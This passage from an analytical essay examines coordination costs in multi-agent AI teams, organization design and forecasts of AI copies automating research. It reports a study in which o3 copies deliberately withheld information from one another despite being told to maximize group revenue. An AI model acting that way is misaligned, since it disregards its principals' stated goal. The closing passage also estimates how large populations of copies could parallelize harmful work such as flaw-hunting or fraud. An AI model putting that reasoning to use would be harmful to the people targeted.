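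A statistical model built to predict which teams would do well explains about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. A version that uses only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measuring overhead, messages and duplicated work adds very little. The full version picked the best structure for 87% of the held-out combinations, but it did not predict success rates well on an entirely new kind of task.

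Kim and colleagues consider their most reliable finding to be that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence is weaker than they suggest. The model term for this effect loses statistical significance when they account for having only six kinds of task. The term that stays significant shows mainly that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well. The office tasks are also an exception, since a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and the best team still did slightly better.

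### More agents on one question

Agents can also be added to a discussion of a single question, where there is no work to divide. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model speak in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far. Eight agents read earlier messages 276 times in total, compared with 15 times for two agents.

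Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did worse in groups than alone. For versions with 70 or 72 billion, accuracy tended to rise as the first few agents were added and then fall as more joined. Larger groups had longer conversations to read, which could explain the fall. To test this, the researchers added filler text so that every group read the same amount. In abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight.

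That suggests long texts weren't the only problem, but the evidence is thin. Each score comes from 17 questions asked three times, so the drop from four agents to eight is four answers out of 51. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a more direct check: run a small pilot and estimate how many agents contribute independent evidence.

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of up to 32 agents running Kimi K2 build web applications. Total token use rose with every increase in team size. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which Wu and colleagues call the most efficient size, but this measure can mislead when the job stays the same. For example, if one agent uses a million tokens to build an application and eight agents use half a million each to build the same one, tokens per agent halve while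 the total quadruples.

They then tested the "surgical team" structure that Brooks had recommended, in which specialists work around one central person. If 32 agents all talk to each other, they form 496 pairs, but if one coordinates the rest, there are only 31 links. The structured teams matched other multi-agent systems on quality and used a similar number of tokens. They took longer despite having fewer links, perhaps because agents had to wait for the coordinator.

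### When copies don't help each other

All these formulas assume that workers pass on what others need. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this assumption with ten copies of a model that had to exchange pieces of information to complete tasks. Messages were free, a public directory listed who had each piece, and every copy was instructed to maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

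| Model | Share of the program's total | If software answers every request | If software makes every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |

The o3 copies could do the work, since they completed nearly all of it when software answered their requests, but they did badly when they had to decide whether to answer each other. In their written reasoning, they often described withholding information as a deliberate strategy, although they gained nothing from it. A small bonus for sharing helped models that deliberately withheld information, and step-by-step instructions helped models that made mistakes.

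Not all of the o3 group's loss was a coordination cost. Each copy had its own revenue, and some seem to have treated the others as competitors, even though they all had the same weights and instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss is closer to a pure coordination cost, because its copies answered nearly every request.

### Locks and overwritten work

Companies have run much larger teams than these experiments did. At the coding company Cursor, agents of equal rank shared a file that listed who was doing what, and each had to lock the file before changing it. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) reports that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some agents also failed to release the lock or crashed while holding it. Amdahl's formula predicts the same output from twenty agents if 30% to 47% of the work has to be done one step at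 a time.

Removing the locks reduced the waiting, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks. Cursor got better results by having planners create tasks and giving each worker one to carry out. This let hundreds of agents spend a week writing a web browser.

New bottlenecks still appeared, as Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Cursor had added an agent to check and merge everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the system, because many agents would rush to fix the same small mistake and get in each other's way. Cursor chose to accept a small, steady number of errors and correct them later.

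In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports a later test in which Cursor's old and new systems each had to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system produced 68,000 sets of changes in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace. But it produced more than 70,000 conflicts between changes, and Cursor had to pause it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests.

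When two workers' changes conflicted, the workers tended to overwrite each other's work or abandon their own. One file in the old run had 7,771 conflicts involving 1,173 agents. The new system gives such conflicts to a separate agent and stops agents from adding to files that have grown too large. Counting changes would have made the old system look far more productive than the new one. This is also a reason to be careful with studies that measure programmers' output by the amount of code they change.

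At Anthropic, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Carlini explains in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) that dividing the work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, 16 agents were no more useful than one because they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

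Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an existing compiler and the rest with the new one, so each agent ran into different bugs. The goal hadn't changed, but the agents could now do much more of the work in parallel, so σ depends partly on how someone arranges the work. Neither company reports timing the same job with many team sizes, so we can't estimate σ or κ from their accounts.

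### Do stronger models change the result?

Better models seem to reduce some of these losses. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with assigned tasks didn't fall significantly short of Amdahl's limit on the most divisible jobs, while teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did. But all three models were slower when agents had to choose their own tasks.

The best team size doesn't always grow as models become more capable. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. The stronger a model is, the less other agents can add on a given task. But people will also give stronger models harder tasks, much as Gustafson expected people with more processors to take on larger problems.

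Cursor's SQLite test used newer models. In one pairing, Claude Fable 5 planned and a cheaper model did the work. This pair eventually passed every test under both the old and new systems, but it wrote 64,305 lines of code for the database engine under the old system and 9,908 under the new one. Cursor had also wanted to use the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents running that model got stuck in runaway loops, which hadn't happened with the other models. Lin attributes the loops to the model's sensitivity to the exact wording of its instructions, which Cursor hadn't had time to adjust.

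## Can work be divided so that little coordination is needed?

Carlini made his sixteen agents useful again just by rearranging their work. Most coordination costs depend on how much tasks affect each other, which a good designer can often reduce before work starts.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning them, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

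If there is a 1% chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon treats each of Hora's attempts as adding five parts, when most succeed and add ten. If adding a part takes a minute, Hora needs about 20 hours per watch and Tempus more than four years of nonstop work.

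Hora's design adds work, though, because he has to join 110 units as well as 1,000 parts. Without any calls, he would take 11% longer than Tempus. His method is faster only if calls come more often than about once every 4,800 parts. In a group, the equivalent of a call might be a colleague changing something that half-finished work depends on.

Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with the interactions within them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room evens out in hours, almost independently of the other rooms, while the whole building takes days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperatures.

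Organizations can reduce coordination by dividing people into teams. If 100 people all have to talk to each other, they form 4,950 pairs. If they are split into ten teams of ten, and one representative from each team talks to the other representatives, only 495 pairs have to talk. This works if teams need only summaries of each other's work.

### Hiding decisions from other teams

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) asked how programmers should divide a program into modules. His example is a program that indexes lines of text by repeatedly moving the first word of each line to the end, then sorting all the resulting lines alphabetically.

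Parnas preferred to give each module of a program a decision that might change, and to hide that decision from the programmers of the other modules. For example, in a program that reads lines of text, shifts their words, sorts the results and prints them, only one module deals with how the computer stores the lines. Other modules get a character from it by giving the line, the word and the position. The obvious division instead has one module for each of the four steps and a fifth to run the others.

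| What changes | Modules affected if they follow the steps | Modules affected if each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Whether all lines stay in memory | All | 1 |
| How the computer packs characters | All | 1 |
| How the program records shifted lines | 3 | 1 |
| When the program sorts | At least 2 | 1 |

The two versions could be identical once assembled, but they differ in what each programmer has to know. In the first, the teams have to design complicated shared tables together before they can work separately. In the second, they mostly have to agree on the names of functions and the data each one takes, so they can start much sooner. Parnas warned that the second version could run more slowly because its modules call each other so often, unless programmers had special tools to remove the extra calls.

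### Three kinds of dependence

Some tasks depend on each other no matter how carefully the work is divided. In 1967, the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of dependence. Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) explain in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* that each kind needs more costly coordination than the last.

| Dependence | Example | What coordinates the work | Links among 12 workers |
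|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Crews search separate areas and combine their results | Rules that everyone follows | None until the end |
| Sequential | A boat crew hands survivors to a helicopter crew | A plan or schedule | 11 handovers |
| Mutual | Designers fit a lens and a camera body to each other | Talking and adjusting during the work | Up to 66 pairs |

*The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) sets out the order in which Thompson expected efficient organizations to group jobs. These organizations would first put mutually dependent jobs together in small local groups with some independence, then group jobs that follow one another, and finally group jobs that are merely similar. If mutual dependence still crossed group boundaries, they would set up a task force. Thompson's scale only ranks the types of dependence, so a manager can't use it to work out whether ten handovers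 take more effort than one pair of people adjusting to each other.

Crémer (1980), in *A Partial Theory of the Optimal Organization of a Bureaucracy*, derived a more exact rule for grouping units into divisions, which is to make the transfers between divisions vary as little as possible. In his model, as Garicano and Prat explain, divisions have to fix what they will send each other before they know what conditions will be, while units within a division can adjust afterwards.

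A large flow can therefore cross a boundary with little coordination if it is predictable. Suppose a mill sends a bakery 100 sacks of flour every day, and the bakery sends a café either 10 or 30 trays of bread, depending on how many customers come. If one manager can run only two of the three businesses, she should run the bakery and the café, because they need to adapt to each other. The flour delivery may be bigger, but it is the same every day, so nobody has to discuss it.

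### Meeting only when something is wrong

Even well-divided work brings occasional surprises. Under management by exception, team members meet only when one of them sees something abnormal. In Marschak and Radner's model, the designer has to decide in advance which observations are abnormal enough to justify a meeting.

Abnormal days were easy to recognize when the two people running separate sites used this method. Suppose instead that the right action at each site is equally likely to be anywhere in a range centred on 0, with the variance still 1 and *k* = 1. Each person calls a meeting if the right action at his own site is more than a certain distance from 0. If a meeting costs *F*, then with the best choice of that distance they meet on a share 1 − 1.5*F* of days.

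| Cost of a meeting | Days with a meeting |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 85% |
| 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 10% |
| 0.67 or more | None |

At a cost of 0.33, meeting by exception saves 0.08 a day compared with either always or never meeting.

The method becomes less useful in a large group, because somebody nearly always sees something abnormal. If each member has an independent 10% chance of an abnormal day, ten people meet on 65% of days and fifty on 99.5%. If the fifty split into ten equal teams that met separately, each team would meet on only 41% of days. But this works only if one team's abnormal days rarely matter to the others.

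### Do products copy the organizations that make them?

An organization's structure may shape the work it does, even though a designer can also choose the structure to suit the work. Conway (1968), in *How do committees invent?*, argued that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, because a team can't effectively pursue designs that require communication between people who have no way to communicate. Brooks named this idea Conway's law. Conway later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the article because he hadn't proved his thesis.

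The related mirroring hypothesis predicts that the ties between people on a project will match the technical links between the parts they make. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) tested it in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures* by comparing pairs of programs that do the same job but come from different kinds of organization. In each pair, one program came from a small, close-knit team, usually in a commercial firm, and the other was open-source software written by volunteers from many organizations and countries.

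They measured the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of other files. For example, suppose a program has three files, and A uses B, which uses C. Changing C could affect all three files, changing B could affect A and B, and changing A could affect only A, so the average for this program is 67%.

| Type of program | Open-source program | Close-knit team's program |
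|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 7.7% | 47.1% |
| Word processor | 8.3% | 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | 23.6% | 54.3% |
| Operating system (Linux and Solaris) | 7.2% | 22.6% |
| Operating system (Linux and XNU) | 7.2% | 24.8% |
| Database | 11.3% | 43.2% |

In every pair, the open-source program was two to six times as modular. The open-source spreadsheet was more modular even though it had more direct links relative to the number of files, so the arrangement of links matters as well as how many there are. In Solaris, changing one file could affect more than 2,400 others on average.

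The close-knit teams also had more closely shared goals, so a common goal doesn't automatically lead people to divide work cleanly. People who can easily ask a colleague for help have less reason to keep their parts separate. But the organizations also differed in location, authority and membership, and MacCormack and colleagues can't separate these effects. The design could also have shaped the organization, since an open-source project may need a modular design to attract many volunteers. Some of the comparisons are indirect, because when the researchers couldn't get a firm's code, they sometimes used the first open release of a program that had begun as a commercial product.

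*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016), a review of 142 studies, suggests that mirroring is common but not universal in firms and industries. *Beyond the "Mirroring" Hypothesis* examined 100 components and supply relationships at three air-conditioning firms. Among components with stable designs, firms and suppliers shared less information about those that were only loosely connected to the rest of the product.

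In the theoretical model from *Grounding the "mirroring hypothesis"*, organizations whose structure perfectly matches the product's do well only if the product has many parts and low complexity. An imperfect match works better for products with few parts and high complexity.

### When there is no clean cut

Marking 1,000 exam papers is easy to divide. The markers need the same marking scheme, and someone has to settle a few unusual cases, but otherwise they can work alone.

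Making an exam timetable does not divide into parts that need little coordination. Suppose there are twelve exams and every pair has at least one student in common, so no two can happen at the same time. If two planners take six exams each, 36 of the 66 possible clashes are between one planner's exams and the other's. Any other equal split leaves the same number. The planners could avoid these clashes by agreeing that one uses only mornings and the other only afternoons, but they might then miss a better timetable in which both planners use mornings and afternoons.

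Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems, but he thought they were common in nature. He argued that complex things built from stable units are the ones that have had time to evolve. This is a reason to expect animals, and perhaps long-established industries, to divide cleanly into parts, but it does not apply to new problems, which have not gone through such selection.

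Dividing a problem also requires a way to tell whether each part is right. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, one person needs about 500 tries to open the safe. If ten people could each work on one dial, the slowest would need about 91 tries. Without the clicks, one person needs about 50 billion billion tries. Ten people could share out the combinations, but each would still have to try about 5 billion billion, because they couldn't tell whether any one dial was right until all ten were.

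Even when a clean division exists, someone has to find it and define the interfaces between the parts before the work begins. Raveendran and colleagues point out that managers often can't do this, because workers discover what the tasks are only by doing them. Demands can also change so quickly that a detailed plan is out of date before it is finished.

Parnas made a small mistake of this kind. His interface specified the order in which one module would list the shifted lines. He later realized that this ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start, without a separate sorting step. Changing such a choice requires changing the interface, and possibly every module that relies on it.

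Suppose a program has ten modules, each with its own team. An ordinary change takes one team a day, while a change to a shared interface takes each of the ten teams a day. If 5% of changes affect the interface, the average change takes 1.45 team-days. If half do, it takes 5.5.

Organizations can have trouble noticing that they need a new division of work. MacCormack and colleagues describe a 1990 study by Henderson and Clark of companies that made photolithography equipment, which prints circuits on computer chips. Each new generation of equipment brought a new market leader. Henderson and Clark traced this to changes in how the components fitted together, which the leading firms handled badly because their structures and routines reflected the previous design.

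### Can AI systems divide the work?

AI systems now divide work for other agents, with mixed results. Cursor's planners kept hundreds of agents busy for a week, but in the sepsis experiment the manager divided the work in a way that left no coder responsible for how well the whole program worked.

In Mieczkowski and colleagues' study, programming teams did better with assigned tasks than with tasks they chose themselves. This suggests that a good division of work matters. It does not show how well an AI planner would divide the work, because the self-organizing teams had no planner. A more direct test would give the same agents the same job under several divisions, some made by an AI planner and some by an experienced engineer.

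A planner also needs time to explain each part. Suppose a job takes one agent a million tokens of writing, and the planner has to write a 1,000-token brief for every part, one after another. If all the agents write at the same speed and reading takes almost no time, dividing the job into *m* equal parts takes as long as writing

1,000*m* + 1,000,000/*m*

tokens. This is lowest with about 32 parts, which makes the group about 16 times as fast as one agent. With 100 parts, it is only nine times as fast, because the last worker has to wait for 100 briefs.

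A second level of planners could save time. If the first planner briefs ten others, and each of them briefs ten workers, the job takes as long as writing 30,000 tokens, so the group is 33 times as fast as one agent. However, this assumes that a brief covering ten parts is no longer than a brief covering one. If it has to be ten times as long, the second level saves no time.

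## How far do these costs limit a large population of AI copies?

In the briefing example, one planner could make good use of only about 32 workers. Some people still expect millions of AI copies to work together far better than humans do, mainly because the copies would share a goal.

Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), as part of a list of digital minds' advantages. The list also appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He wrote that human groups are full of inefficiencies because it is nearly impossible to give a large group a single purpose. A "copy clan", a set of almost identical programs with a common goal, would avoid those inefficiencies. He also suggested that a billion copies could synchronize their databases every hour, so that each would know what any of the others had learned.

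The copy clan removes incentive conflict, which is all Bostrom claims for it. The claim about hourly synchronization concerns coordination costs and is harder to take literally. If each of a billion copies learned ten tokens of new facts in an hour, the shared database would grow by ten billion tokens. A copy could store that much text, but it couldn't read it all before the next update arrived.

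### Do most losses come from conflicting goals?

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, used the argument to make an economic forecast. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Companies benefit from growing until the added cost of running them outweighs the gains. Dai expects this cost to be much lower for copies of one AGI, because they can ask each other for information and believe the answer.

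Suppose one division of a company makes a part for $4, and the part is equally likely to be worth $5 or $10 to another division. Only the buyer knows which. A selfish seller will ask $10, which earns $3 on average, because asking $5 would earn only $1. Half the time the part is worth only $5, so the buyer refuses and the company loses $1 of value. Copies with the same goal would never lose the sale, because the buyer would have no reason to lie about what the part was worth.

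The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this doesn't remove the costs that arise when copies know different things. His problem when he worked in large companies was that the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he disagreed with the company's aims.

Dai thought such costs were much smaller, and pointed to a structure Robin Hanson had described. In it, a company whose members share a goal can let each division run like a separate firm, while the head office looks for the rare cases where coordinating them would add value. Merging would then never make the divisions worse off. Shah objected that divisions of one company stop competing, so the company learns less about which of them work well, though he guessed this effect was small. He came to agree that conflicting interests cause much larger losses than anything else.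 Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had also written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai asked Hanson what the other factors were and got no reply.

Dai's argument is a good reason to think that copies lose little by belonging to one large organization, but it is much less helpful for estimating how much they gain. If a million copies work as a thousand separate divisions, they avoid most coordination costs but produce a thousand separate results. This arrangement is fine for running shops but much less useful for designing one engine.

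*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* takes the opposite view to Dai. One commenter objected that information problems nearly always occur alongside differing goals and a lack of trust, which may cause the information problems. Nobody in these exchanges measured the losses from information problems or from differing goals, and the two may be hard to separate. In Garicano and Rayo's two-word example, the loss from self-interest nearly doubled once the agents could say as much as they liked.

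### A company run by one mind

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, imagines Google with copies of one AI chief executive in place of its 30,000 middle managers. The copies set strategy for every product, review every code change and answer customers. They pass on what they learn to a central version, which absorbs it through summaries, direct changes to its weights, or latent representations (the numbers a model uses internally in place of words). Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", and thinks everything the copies know would get due consideration. He is 25% sure the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

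Copies could save time by exchanging latent representations instead of putting their thoughts into words. But even with clear messages, a central mind would need computing power to properly consider everything that millions of copies had seen. Changing the weights also takes time. If a company merges its copies' lessons every night, a copy that discovers a fault at nine in the morning still has to message anyone who needs to know that day.

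Patel expects the copies to specialize heavily, which would bring back the problem of finding the copy that can help. In a footnote, he also suggests that firms may want copies to keep communicating in tokens, because compressing a thought forces the sender to work out what matters.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make a more formal case that AI favours central control. They argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection to central planning by turning tacit local knowledge into data and letting headquarters process more of it.

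In their model, headquarters can coordinate only as many branches as it can process. Suppose a chain has 100 cafés, and a manager acting alone can realize half the return on his own effort. If headquarters can process 20 cafés, coordination must multiply the return on effort by more than 7.6 to guarantee that central control is better. If it can process all 100, a factor of about 1.5 is enough. The advantage of local control in the model is that managers work harder when they own their cafés. Copies that share a goal wouldn't need that incentive, so their main limit would be how much headquarters can process.

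The historical evidence on whether information technology centralizes decisions is mixed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out samples, and how Walmart's headquarters took over deciding what each store should stock. But Brynjolfsson's own studies from the 1990s linked information technology to smaller and more decentralized firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that some decisions will stay local even if AI makes all of them. For example, a rover on Mars that is about to hit a rock can't wait several minutes for instructions.

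### What is a thousandfold increase worth?

Forecasters who study AI doing AI research usually assume that multiplying the number of researchers by *N* has the same effect as making the original researchers work *N*^λ times as fast, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.4, having a thousand times as many researchers has the same effect as making the original ones work about 16 times as fast.

| λ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the researchers | From a million times | Increase in researchers needed for a tenfold speed-up |
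|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 10 billion times |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 100,000 times |
| 0.4 | 16 | 251 | 316 times |
| 0.55 | 45 | 2,000 | 66 times |

Tom Davidson, who has published several such forecasts, wrote that he would now use a median of about 0.4 for λ. He added that there is very little evidence to pin it down, and that he thinks the economist Tamay Besiroglu sees some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Other forecasters have defended values from about 0.1 to 0.55. With a thousandfold increase, the low end of that range gives a doubling and the high end a 45-fold speed-up, so a forecast that depends on λ is partly a guess.

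A single λ may not apply to both small and large changes. If λ is 0.4, a thousand researchers are as good as a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which sounds reasonable. But they are also only as good as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe.

Estimates of λ from human research also include losses that copies might not have. A growing field tends to recruit weaker researchers, but all copies are equally able. Rival human laboratories keep secrets and repeat each other's work, partly because their incentives conflict. Avoiding these losses would raise λ for copies, but copies are also more likely than people to have the same ideas, which would lower it.

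A low λ also matters less if a company can choose between more copies and faster ones. Suppose it can run either a thousand copies at normal speed or a hundred copies at ten times that speed. With λ at 0.4, the thousand copies would make progress 16 times as fast as one normal-speed copy, and the hundred fast copies 63 times as fast. However, the fast copies would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

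### A ceiling on useful researchers

Any fixed λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

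Trammell proposes that the speed of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or *parallelization technology*, which is whatever lets people or machines divide research, do the parts at the same time and put the results together. Suppose current tools allow at most 10,000 researchers to work usefully at once. With λ at 0.4, going from 10,000 researchers to a million would speed up progress 6.3 times, but in Trammell's model the added researchers would make no difference until the tools improved.

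Amdahl's law also has a ceiling, but Trammell's can rise. Carlini raised it for his compiler project when he found a way to give each of sixteen agents different bugs, and Trammell's own example is Anthropic's development of agent teams. What matters for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate, is how quickly the ceiling rises:

| How quickly parallelization technology improves | What happens once AI does all the research |
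|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Progress accelerates as the usual models predict |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | Progress still accelerates, but less quickly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but doesn't keep accelerating |

The usual models depend on how many doublings software has improved by each time the total research effort behind it doubled. If that number is above one, AI that does its own research should keep speeding up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports evidence that this could happen, and Davidson's median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In Trammell's model, a number below one still rules out an explosion on a fixed supply of computing, but a number above one is no longer enough to show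 that an explosion would happen, because it comes from a period when Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit.

Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling is low, and he expects that moving from human to AI researchers could raise it a lot at once, because new copies can start with identical weights and contexts and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He also lists gains that don't depend on the number of copies, such as better judgement about which experiments to run. Copies also won't leave to start a competitor. They are currently less varied than human teams, though developers may eventually make them more varied than any human team. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

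Trammell argues that a large one-time gain still leaves a ceiling, which a fast-growing population could reach. Nobody knows where that ceiling is. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT faster to train. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents begin to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools let the group grow larger before that happens. The fixed period matters because progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, whatever the size of the group.

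### Steps that can't start early

Some waiting would remain even if copies coordinated perfectly. Suppose the copies have to work out where a set of billiard balls will be after a thousand collisions. Each collision depends on the one before, so no copy can start on the 500th until the result of the 499th is known.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls such problems inherently serial. It argues that they include parts of mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making, and that today's highly parallel AI models face fundamental limits on them. Computer scientists generally believe, but haven't proved, that some problems a single computer can solve in polynomial time can't be solved dramatically faster with any practical number of processors. Bostrom lists fast sequential processing among the advantages of computers over brains, but adding copies doesn't increase the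 sequential speed of each one.

Copies can sometimes avoid waiting for a result by preparing for every outcome. Suppose a research project needs 20 experiments in a row, each lasting three days, and each result points to one of ten possible next experiments. Running them one at a time takes 60 days. If the copies run an experiment alongside all ten of its possible successors, they cover two steps at once and finish in 30 days, using 11 experiments each time and 110 in total. To finish in 15 days, they have to cover four steps at once, which takes 1,111 experiments each time and 5,555 in total. The first halving of the time multiplies the number of experiments by 5.5, and the second multiplies it by about 50.

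This waiting limits how useful a large population is, even though it isn't a coordination cost. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a similar limit for AI that improves itself. Growth can't approach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of improvement quickly shrinks towards zero.

### What copying changes

Copying a model affects the various sources of loss very differently:

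| Source of loss | What copying does | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | Removes it, if the copies really share a goal | Copies may compete if each has its own score |
| Training new members | Removes most of it | Each new copy has to read its context |
| Finding someone with the right skill | Removes it among identical copies | Finding the copy that has read a particular fact |
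| Different starting beliefs | Reduces it | Differences from context, chance and further training |
| Misunderstood messages | Reduces it | Messages that leave out something the reader needed |
| Reading reports | Reduces the time per report | Total reading still grows with the group |
| Missing what only one member knows | Reduces it if software passes on the facts | Copies often don't mention such facts unprompted |
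| Computing a joint plan | Leaves it | The worst cases are as hard as before |
| Keeping one agreed record | Leaves most of it | Distance, crashes and late messages |
| Waiting for earlier steps | Leaves it | Faster chips help, but more copies don't |
| Deciding who does what | Makes matching easier and dividing harder | Someone has to number the copies or name a leader |
| Shared mistakes | Makes them worse | A thousand votes may be worth only one or two |

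Copying helps most where people lose time because they have different training and interests, and least where the loss comes from being in separate places or having to act in order. Developers can reduce shared mistakes by training copies differently, but the copies may then find it harder to understand and predict each other. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the task, as in Prat's comparison of similar and mixed teams.

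Some of these effects also depend on the software around the model. Current copies often fail to share facts that a program could share for them, so their conversations are a poor guide to what a well-designed system could do. A company that already knows which facts matter can fix this fairly easily. If nobody knows, the system has to share far more text, and someone has to read it.

### A hundred thousand daily reports

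Suppose 100,000 copies each write a 500-token report, about a page of text, at the end of the day. The reports total 50 million tokens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the context of leading models in 2025 at roughly 200,000 to a million tokens. A copy with a million-token context could therefore read 2,000 of the reports, or 2%, if its context held nothing else.

The next table assumes that reading costs $1 per million tokens and that reports fill at most half of each copy's million-token context.

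| Arrangement | Tokens read per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy reads every report, in batches | 5 trillion | $5 million |
| 100 coordinators read 1,000 reports each, and a head reads their summaries | 50.5 million | $50 |
| The same, and every copy also reads a 5,000-token digest | 550 million | $550 |
| Checkers read the reports in overlapping batches, so that every pair meets in some context | 10 billion | $10,000 |

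Collecting the reports is cheap. Sending a short digest back to everyone costs about ten times as much, because 100,000 copies have to read it. Still, $550 a day is almost nothing for an organization with 100,000 skilled workers, and no one person in a human company of that size could read a useful summary of everybody's work each evening. On this evidence, Patel is right that an AI chief executive could know far more about a company than a human one.

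The hierarchy still discards most of the detail. Each coordinator's summary can have 5,000 tokens, or five for each report. Two copies may make changes that will break each other's work, and finding the conflict may require reading both full reports. A coordinator can do that only if it receives both, and only 1% of the roughly five billion pairs of reports go to the same coordinator.

The last row of the table shows a way to catch the rest. Software divides the reports into 200 blocks of 500 and gives each of 19,900 checkers a different pair of blocks, so every pair of reports appears in at least one checker's context. No human organization could afford this much reading, but here it costs about ten cents per worker per day. A checker could still overlook a conflict among its 1,000 reports. The method could also miss a problem that shows up only when someone combines three or four reports,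 as with the village leaders who had to find the one safe evacuation route.

A larger context would raise these limits but not remove them. A copy with room for 50 million tokens could hold every report, but a population of ten million would again write a hundred times more than one copy could hold.

Using fewer resources to read reports also doesn't shorten the delay before someone acts on a conflict. The copies in this example learn of a conflict at the end of the day, when they may already have wasted a day's work. Reporting every hour would reduce the wasted work but give them up to 24 times as much to read.

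### In a contest with people

People face almost every loss listed above, and they also have conflicting interests. A limit on how well copies coordinate therefore gives people an advantage only if the copies depend more on coordination than people do.

Shared goals may even matter more when adding workers does little to speed up research. Suppose conflicts of interest halve the speed of a human research group, while an equally able group of copies has none. With λ at 0.4, the human group would need 5.7 times as many researchers to match the copies' speed, and with λ at 0.2 it would need 32 times as many. How much conflicts of interest slow research is as uncertain as λ, so this example shows only that the two numbers have to be considered together.

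The kind of task matters at least as much. Some harmful tasks, such as searching for security flaws or sending fraudulent messages, divide easily because the copies can work separately and a single success may be enough. If each of 100,000 copies has an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a serious flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. Shared habits could make the copies' searches overlap. If they overlapped so much that they were equivalent to only 1,000 independent searches, the chance would fall below 10%. But giving each copy different software to search would avoid much of the overlap and take hardly any coordination.

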